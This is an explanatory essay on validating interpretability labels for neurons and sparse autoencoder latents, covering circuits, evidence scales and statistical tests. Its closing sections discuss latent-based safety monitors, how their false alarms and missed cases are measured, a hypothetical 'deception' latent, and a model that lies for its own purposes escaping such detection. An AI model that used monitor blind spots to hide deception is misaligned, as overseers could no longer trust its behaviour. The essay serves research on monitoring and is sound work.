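If a neuron helped represent both "John" and "refrigerator", its single output vector would add some of both whenever it fired on that pole, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. If models routinely used this form of superposition, mixed output vectors should be common. The 1% figure is therefore good evidence against it, but is compatible with neurons that fire on many unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does. The figure could be too low because somebody has to judge which concepts are unrelated, and because the lens only shows what a vector does to words, so it would reveal little about a neuron that mainly changes how confident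 the model is.

Shone and Dunlap also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Switching off one of these neurons may therefore not remove the fact, even if its label is correct.

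### Detectors, steering and "Who are you?"

In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tried to use neurons for safety tasks. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on their top-activating passages, automatic labels and J-lens readings. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a neuron's output vector to change what the model does.

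It makes sense that neurons did better at steering, because steering uses only the neuron's output vector and the experimenter decides when to add it. A detector depends on when the neuron fires, so missed cases and false alarms both count against it.

Neurons may also be easier to follow when a model is trained further than latents are when a dictionary is retrained. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models.

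Neurons can be described by their output alone. The website *Neuron Persona Library* catalogues the results of pushing each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up.

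These descriptions are hard to interpret. The first push was 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and the creators reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. A single neuron would hardly ever contribute that much in normal use. The replies also come from one prompt, and a language model labelled them without human checks. When the creators reran 580 clear cases under slightly different computing conditions, 536 came out the same. So the smallpox reply is probably a real effect of a very large push, but it is weak evidence that the neuron has anything to do with smallpox when it fires without being pushed.

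### Circuits made of neurons

A better way to find out what neurons normally do is to leave a few of them alone and disable the rest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" and not "do". They measured how strongly the model prefers the right verb, then:

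1. changed the subject from singular to plural, and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed;
2. multiplied that change by an estimate of how much the neuron's activation affects the preference;
3. kept the neurons with the largest results, which form the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations.

The share of the original preference that survives is the circuit's faithfulness:

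$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}}-m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, measured with only the circuit working normally, with no neurons working normally, and with the whole model working normally. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference. Fixing those neurons at their averages and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of it. These neurons are a tiny fraction of the total, since the model has about 459,000 neurons and Arora and colleagues count a neuron again for each token.

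Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller than circuits built from neurons. This is surprising because neurons did so badly in earlier comparisons, but Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits used the MLP's outputs as its "neurons". Those outputs are the sum of all the layer's output vectors, and circuits made from them had to be about 100 times larger. The outputs have no special axes, for the same reason that BERT's sentence embeddings have none, whereas the neurons' activations come straight from a nonlinear step.

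*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect this difference. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, all 459,000 neurons write to the same 4,096 numbers. She also thinks that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, the neurons may not need a dictionary even though the residual stream does. These arguments are mostly about what an efficient network would do, so they support the experiments but don't replace them.

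Researchers can identify a circuit of neurons that matter for a task, but they still have to work out what each neuron contributes. In a harder task, where the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as the one from city to state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. This supports the group's label for this task, though the same neurons may do other things elsewhere.

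### One main job per pole

Cammarata makes the strongest claim about individual neurons, estimating from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. By contrast, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which he started.

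Part of the increase arises because he counts each pole separately, so a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one job in only 81% of neurons. Looking at the text that follows also helps. A tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

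Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as gradual extensions, like those in his work on image networks. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A label based on the final top examples might be "home improvement", and the neuron's early history would explain the odd exceptions to that label.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends heavily on thresholds, especially on how far down the activation range one goes. A Trump neuron also activates more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the *Titanic* neuron does so for other voyages and steam engines. He thinks that still lower activations mostly add related things. But "one main job with related offshoots" is a much looser standard than a detector needs, and a monitor that used this neuron to find mentions of the *Titanic*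 would still raise false alarms about steam engines. Cammarata would probably accept this, since he thinks the exact percentage matters less than why different things share a neuron.

### Why strong activations might be enough

A label's poor fit to weak activations would matter much less if those activations made no difference to the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether they do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. On every token, the researchers kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

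It isn't obvious in advance that this would work, because many small contributions can add up. Take a made-up layer of 100 neurons whose output vectors all have length 1. Eight have an activation of 5 and 92 have an activation of 0.3, so the weak ones supply 27.6 of the 67.6 units of total activation, or 41%. If the output vectors are at right angles, however, their combined length depends on the squares:

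$$\sqrt{8\times5^2} = 14.1,\qquad \sqrt{92\times0.3^2} = 2.9$$

Removing the weak neurons then takes away a vector only a fifth as long as the one that remains. If all the weak neurons pushed in the same direction, they would add a vector of length 27.6 and could outweigh the strong ones. The small rise in loss suggests that this mostly doesn't happen, at least not in ways that matter for predicting ordinary text.

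The average loss may still hide damage in rare cases. Suppose the loss was 2.0 before the change and 2.058 after it. If the rise were spread evenly, the probability of a typical right answer would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. But the average would be the same if the loss rose by 5.8 on 1% of tokens and didn't change on the rest, which would make the right answers on that 1% about 330 times less likely.

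The descriptions in this work came from AI agents that ran experiments on the neurons. Tigges and colleagues gave each description to a language model acting as a judge and tested it in three ways:

| Task for the judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate the neuron's activation on each token, in its strong range | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage |
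| Write text that activates the neuron | Text that exceeds anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

For the simulation test, they switched off the neuron, which harmed the model, and then substituted the simulated activations. If a simulation could reduce the loss by at most 8 units, a score of 73% would mean that it reduced the loss by about 5.8. Like the stricter of OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 labels, this test weights errors by how much they affect the model. The writing task shows that a description can lead to text that activates the neuron more strongly than any collected example, as one would hope if the description captures the cause.

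Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use it, then grouped activations with the same computational role into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

These results are good evidence for describing strong activations first, but weaker evidence for reading the top twenty examples. Tigges and colleagues use "strong" to mean roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations. Over a billion tokens, the top 3% is 30 million activations, and the top twenty could all come from one unusual part of that range. The agents could also test their guesses before settling on a description, which a person reading a list of examples cannot do.

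### Easy contrasts and larger models

The 95% comes from a fairly easy test. EleutherAI describes this kind of detection as easier than predicting activations token by token, and random passages rarely contain the near misses that would show a description is too broad. The simulation test is harder because the judge has to predict how the activation changes from token to token. But it covers only the range where the neuron is already strongly active, so it is less useful for detecting false alarms elsewhere.

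The choice of texts matters too. testingthewaters proposes testing whether a neuron's description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. On ordinary text, the prompt may often be enough to predict the behaviour, so the suggested tests include patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt and rare tokens that make models behave strangely.

The sparsity result has had the most direct follow-up. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. Seventeen of the models are dense, which means that every neuron in the MLP layers is available for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

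| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so even the largest of these models needed almost three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues report. Their 7.8% excludes a shared expert that is active on every token, which they left intact. If the shared expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. Weak activations thus seem to matter more in dense models, such as Qwen3-32B, the source of Cammarata's 90%.

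The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only numbers, a neuron that fires on most numbers will seem to have a narrow function. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues used, which inneratom-ai has not yet checked, because the choice of expert there depends much less on the token itself.

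A rising number of neurons is not evidence that each one has several functions, because a larger model may use more knowledge on every token. If 286,000 neurons had one function each, they would still be clean in Cammarata's sense. inneratom-ai tested sparsity rather than labels, and plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

Clean neurons are of limited use when there are so many of them, since nobody can read 286,000 labels for each token. But a few hundred neurons may be enough to explain a particular choice, such as "does" over "do". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since a model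 can have neurons that are easy to label one at a time and still do most of its computation in combinations that nobody has traced.

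## What the cases have in common and the tests a label needs

The table gives one example from each of the eight cases. In the first two rows the names came from loadings, and in the others they came from the inputs that activate a unit.

| Case | First impression | Further check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's metal boxes | Compactness, intensity and shortness | Comparison with the properties that determined the measurements | Failed. A better analysis found thickness, width and length, but still merged density with price |
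| General intelligence | One ability behind every test score | Simulations without any such ability | Narrowed to a summary of the correlations, with the cause undecided |
| BERT's neuron 221 | The meaning of songs | Wikipedia and novels | Narrowed to Quora questions |
| InceptionV1's neuron 55 | Cats and cars | Images that suppress the neuron, and more kinds that excite it | Failed, according to Cammarata, who proposes "V shapes" |
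| GPT-2's best-scoring labels | Single topics, such as days of the week | Sentences that fit the label, and strings that fire the neuron | Failed for many neurons |
| Claude 3 Sonnet's "brain sciences" latent | Brain sciences | Passages clearly on the topic | Narrowed, since the latent is silent on most of them |
| A Supreme Court citation latent | Country names in citations | A dictionary retrained with a new seed | The label survived, but the new dictionary had no similar latent |
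| Llama's neuron 2760 | Two unrelated topics | Its output vector | Failed. The neuron adds "John" in both |

Wrong labels are probably less common than the table suggests, because researchers are more likely to write up a surprising failure. The label for the Arabic script latent still fit once people ignored the latent's weakest activations. The label for the code error latent also still fit when researchers tested it on inputs written to challenge it.

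### Three separate faults

The names that failed did so for different reasons, and the remedy for one does not help with the others.

- **Too few kinds of input.** Neuron 221 looked like a song neuron because the first collection contained only Quora questions. Other corpora, weaker activations and inputs on which the unit stays silent can all expose this fault.
- **A unit that is not unique.** Random directions in BERT had top sentences as coherent as those of the neurons, and rotated factors fit test scores equally well. More text does not help, because the rival units can have accurate labels too. Researchers have to compare the unit with its rivals.
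- **A name that goes beyond the measurements.** "General intelligence" names a cause on the basis of correlations, and "brain sciences" names a whole topic on the basis of a latent's strongest activations. A more modest name would have been correct in both cases. Keeping the ambitious name requires a different kind of evidence.

One label can have several of these faults. Tom Swift's "intensity" depended on one shipment of boxes, and he took it to be a property of metal objects in general.

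### Matching the tests to the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of claim separately. For a description of what a feature responds to, they count selected activating examples as weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen inputs as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires difficult negative examples, and the description must also distinguish the feature from similar ones. The cases suggest a procedure along the same lines:

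1. State the claim, and say what result would refute it.
2. Collect inputs from several corpora that nobody used to write the label. Cover the whole activation range, including zero and, for neurons that have them, negative activations.
3. Measure specificity and sensitivity, using near misses as well as random negatives.
4. Run the same tests on random directions in the same layer and on an untrained copy of the network.
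5. If the unit is a latent, retrain the dictionary and look for it again.
6. Change the unit's activation, and check that the effect fits the label and that little else changes.

Few labels need all six steps:

| Claim | Steps |
|---|---|
| The label describes when the unit fires | 1 to 3 |
| The unit is special, and not just one direction among many with good labels | 1 to 4 |
| The model uses the unit for the labelled concept | 1 to 3, and 6 |
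| The unit is one of the model's own parts | All six, which still may not settle it |

The last row is pessimistic because the "blue triangle" latent could pass every step even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

The first step matters because people can usually find a reason to dismiss a disappointing result. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, from a website on standards of evidence in interpretability, calls it circular to judge a label by how well it fits its top examples, because the label was based on those examples. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud wants researchers to register a prediction before they generate any test data, then test it blind on models they have not used.

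*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* offers a workable design for the second step. It uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's, so a label's score depends less on how one model interprets text. But separate articles don't protect against the BERT problem if they all come from the same kind of source.

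Near misses often show that a label is too broad. *SAGE* (2025) describes an AI agent that tests labels by writing its own examples. One latent in the language model Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it did not fire on "won't" or "don't". The agent narrowed the label to "can't". Another latent fired on locks in program code but did not fire on a sentence about locking a door.

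*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives similar examples. Texts written to fit the label "web development instructions" did not activate the latent, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. A latent supposedly for third-person singular verbs responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both papers use these examples to promote their own methods, so the examples are little evidence of how common such mistakes are. However, a few well-chosen sentences were enough to find each mistake.

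### Rare firings and balanced tests

Most tests of labels use about as many inputs that activate the feature as inputs that don't. This can make a label look far better than it would on ordinary text.

Suppose a unit fires on 1 passage in 1,000. A reader who has only the label correctly picks out 95% of these passages, but also wrongly picks out 2% of the passages on which the unit is silent. On a balanced test, the reader is right 96.5% of the time. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the same error rates give these numbers:

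| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the label | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Does not fit | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 4.5% of the passages that fit the label activate the unit, so the label has a sensitivity of 4.5%, although its specificity is 95%. Accuracy on ordinary text is still about 98%, so it would not reveal the problem either.

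In general, if the unit fires on a share $p$ of passages, and the reader picks out a share $s$ of those and a share $q$ of the rest, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)q}$$

When $p$ is small, $q$ matters most. To raise the sensitivity to 50% in this example, the reader would have to cut wrong picks from 2% to about 0.1%.

Small tests can't measure low error rates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 random silent texts per latent. A reader who wrongly picks 2% of silent texts has a 36% chance of making no mistake on 50 of them. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 silent texts with no wrong picks.

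Near misses make errors easier to find, but their share of ordinary text matters too. If near misses make up 5% of ordinary passages and the reader wrongly picks 40% of them, those errors alone amount to 2% of ordinary passages. A test can therefore consist mostly of near misses, as long as the researcher weights each group by how common it is in ordinary text before calculating sensitivity.

### Recurrence and intervention

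A unit that recurs may not do what its label suggests. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that help the language models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 start translating, using four combinations of languages for the instruction, source text and translation. This tests recurrence across languages within one dictionary, not recurrence after retraining. In each model, 22 latents appeared in all four combinations.

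The researchers then switched each latent off, or doubled its activation, and measured translation quality with an automatic score called COMET. A latent that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when switched off. They concluded that only one latent in each model had this effect. The evidence is clear for Gemma 2, where doubling that latent raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points and no other latent came close to doing this consistently. It is weaker for Gemma 3, where six other latents also changed the score in the expected direction in all eight measurements, though mostly by less.

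One of the Gemma 3 latents shows why it helps to test both switching a latent off and amplifying it. Switching this one off lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, far more than switching off any other. In an experiment that only removed latents, it would have looked like the best candidate for a translation latent. But doubling it also lowered the score in all four combinations, so it probably does something more general that translation depends on.

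How the researcher makes the change also matters. An autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly. If the researcher edits a latent and then replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with the new reconstruction, the model also loses everything that the autoencoder had missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latent's contribution:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_i'-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

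This formula leaves the model unchanged when the latent keeps its original activation, as it should. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest trying edits of the same size that should not matter, using replacement activations that occur naturally, and measuring other behaviour.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may do the same job. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". He found latents that responded very selectively to particular names. Switching one off reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with a typical preference of 3.7. But with fifteen switched off at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

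The most selective latents in this experiment also tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). This result comes from one task in one small model, but it is a reason not to choose latents for intervention by how selectively they fire. When Munigety changed the names, objects or wording in the prompts, the latents' effects weakened considerably, even where their firing patterns persisted. Causal tests therefore need varied inputs as much as tests of the label do.

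### Agreement with the right measures, and disagreement with the wrong ones

Psychologists have a systematic way to check whether a measure tracks the property in its name. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. They look for four things:

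- Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree reasonably well.
- They should agree better than measures that share neither the trait nor the method.
- They should also agree better than measures of different traits that use the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same way whichever method is used.

A test of social intelligence failed these checks. Its subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states. Three subtests of mental alertness used similar methods: learning, comprehension and vocabulary. Averaging the correlations that Campbell and Fiske report gives:

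| Pairs of subtests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both measure social intelligence | 0.28 |
| One of each, using different methods | 0.33 |
| One of each, using similar methods | 0.42 |

The social intelligence subtests correlated less with one another than with tests of something else. Someone who looked only at the first row would have seen three positive correlations and might have concluded that the subtests measured a common ability.

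The same comparison works for a latent. Suppose a latent has the label "deception", and researchers also have a classifier trained to recognise deceptive passages and people's ratings of the same passages. They collect the equivalent measures for fiction, because stories contain many lies. The table shows two invented results:

| Correlation of the "deception" latent with | If the label is right | If it responds to fiction |
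|---|---|---|
| The deception classifier | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| People's ratings of deception | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The "fiction" latent | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The fiction classifier | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| People's ratings of fiction | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The fiction measures show that the label is wrong, although correlations of 0.45 and 0.40 with measures of deception might look like decent support for it.

This comparison works only if the passages include honest fiction and deception outside fiction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sentiment and topic: testing whether they vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other does not. Density and price could not be separated in Armstrong's boxes because there were no such cases.

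Campbell and Fiske also distinguish reliability (agreement between very similar methods) from validity (agreement between very different ones). Retraining a dictionary with a new seed is closer to a test of reliability, since both dictionaries share the same sparsity penalty. Human ratings are a more independent check. A classifier trained on the same layer is somewhere in between, because it reads the same activations as the latent.

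They describe every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because the method always contributes part of the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise asks researchers to consider, before any other inference, how much of an interpretation depends on the measurement.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the original version of the method has no significance tests and mixes real disagreement with measurement error. If people's ratings have a reliability of 0.6, for example, a latent's correlation of 0.55 with them corresponds to about $0.55/\sqrt{0.6} = 0.71$ with error-free ratings. Marsh and colleagues estimate such corrections from several indicators of each trait. They also note that one researcher may want to study what another treats as an unwanted effect of the method.

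Few latents have been tested this way. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* sets out a matrix for sparse autoencoder features and leaves it almost empty, on the grounds that nobody has compared them across methods. That claim is too strong, because Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption by comparing their first-letter latents with trained classifiers. But such comparisons are still rare for the abstract concepts that matter most to safety.

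A related check compares a latent with its neighbours. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 hand-labelled latents from two models. Experts had given them only 235 different labels, and 101 latents were labelled "plural nouns". On average, knowing the label still left as much uncertainty about which latent it described as a choice among about seven equally likely latents.

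McCann proposes giving a judge the label and two texts, one that activates only the intended latent and one that activates only a similar latent. If the judge can't tell which text belongs to the label, the label does not identify the latent. With eight similar latents and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as an ordinary score.

A shared label can still be correct. All 101 latents might respond to plural nouns, in different layers or contexts. But it is a mistake to write about "the plural noun feature" as if there were only one, or to switch off one such latent and expect the model to lose the concept. McCann's lower-compute correction, which divides a label's score by the number of latents that share it, seems too harsh because it would cut the score of a perfectly accurate "plural nouns" label to about 1% of the original.

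### Published scales of evidence

Several groups proposed scales in 2026 for grading claims about a model's internals. They differ mainly in how the levels fit together.

| Scheme | Levels | How they fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | Weak, moderate and stronger evidence | Separate criteria for description, prediction, mechanism and control |
| Shi and colleagues | Representation, accessibility, identification, functional substitution, causal deployment, mechanistic faithfulness | Meeting one level need not imply meeting another |
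| Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* | Proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, validated | Each level requires all the earlier ones, and the weakest kind of evidence sets the limit |
| Joshi and colleagues | Association, intervention, counterfactual | Evidence at one level doesn't support claims at a higher one |

All of these would treat an accurate label as a modest achievement. Joshi and colleagues consider a label that predicts activations on new text only an association. *Verdicts* describes a latent whose top contexts are mostly nouns, whose direction resembles a known "noun" direction, and whose activation tracks the model's confidence on grammatical tasks. That latent remains at the lowest level, "proposed", because nobody has intervened on it.

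The schemes differ in how they grade accurate but unstable latents, such as Jedryszek and Crook's zinc-binding detectors. The weakest-link rule would keep such a latent at "proposed" because its measurement is unreliable, however well it performed. On Lamsiyah and colleagues' scale, it could get credit for prediction while its role in the model remained open. The weakest-link rule makes sense for the claim that a model contains a certain mechanism, but grading each claim separately seems better for labels in general.

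The top level of Joshi and colleagues' scheme covers claims about what would have happened on the same input if something inside the model had been different. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The claims seem easier to check in networks than in people, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is still hard to know whether the change altered deception, for example, or something that usually accompanies it.

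None of these scales is an established standard. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose that researchers develop shared guidelines by continually reviewing one another's work, and pair common errors with checks. For sparse autoencoders, they recommend measuring missed cases and testing for absorption. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A researcher could carry out every step above but use near misses that are too easy or a random baseline that is too weak.

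### How much a wrong label costs

For someone exploring a model, a wrong label usually wastes only an afternoon. A label made quickly can suggest where to look, and the next experiment will probably expose it if it is wrong. It makes more sense to test the few latents that a conclusion depends on than to test every latent in a dictionary of millions.

A monitor is different because its errors continue after the research is finished. Munigety calculated the costs for an imagined service that drafts replies to customers. If 2% of replies contain an error and each missed error costs $50, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 replies without a monitor. With false alarms at $0.42 each, the best monitor reduced the expected cost to $8.96.

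The saving depends heavily on the 2%. If the monitor misses nothing, $8.96 pays for about 21 false alarms per 1,000 replies. At that false alarm rate, the monitor would cost more than it saved if fewer than about one reply in 5,500 contained an error. Serious misbehaviour by a model may be much rarer than that, though missing it could cost far more than $50. The operator needs to know the unit's error rates on the text it will monitor.

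Another reason an audit finding needs strong evidence is that people who never saw the experiments will rely on it. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that later found both were partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

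### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers think this concern with correct labels is misplaced, and that a feature is good if it helps with a task. Their argument is strongest when the task has a measurable result. If adding a latent's direction makes a model answer in French, and other tests show no harm, the user may not care whether "French" is the best description of the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can still be useful for control when the explanation of its mechanism is wrong.

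However, sparse autoencoders are often less useful than simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review two large comparisons in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder latents did no better than classifiers built on the model's own activations. Across 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning were better than autoencoders at making a model write about a given concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling a model's output language in which a simple direction scored 84.5 and an autoencoder-based one scored 42.3, although the two methods edited different layers.

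Peng and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, a researcher might want to know how the two parties' speeches in the US Congress differ. One latent had the label "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". The researcher can have people mark which speeches do this and check whether one party does it more. The latent only supplied the idea, so it doesn't matter if its label was slightly wrong or if a retrained dictionary would lack that latent.

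This is a convincing defence of weak labels for studying texts, because the researcher can test the hypothesis without using the latent again. Researchers can also test some hypotheses about models this way, such as that a model gives worse advice to people who make spelling mistakes.

Usefulness on one task is less reassuring when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Success shows that it works under the tested conditions, but not that it will work against new ways of getting around the model's safeguards. A correct description becomes useful in its own right here, because predicting where the intervention will fail requires some idea of why it works.

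Some claims have no task to measure. Suppose an auditor reports that a model's deception latent never fired during a test, and concludes that the model was not lying. Nobody has a list of the model's real lies to check this against. The auditor could train a copy of the model to lie on known occasions and count how often the latent fires on them. That would measure the label's sensitivity, although a model trained to lie for a test may represent its lies differently from one that learned to lie for its own purposes.
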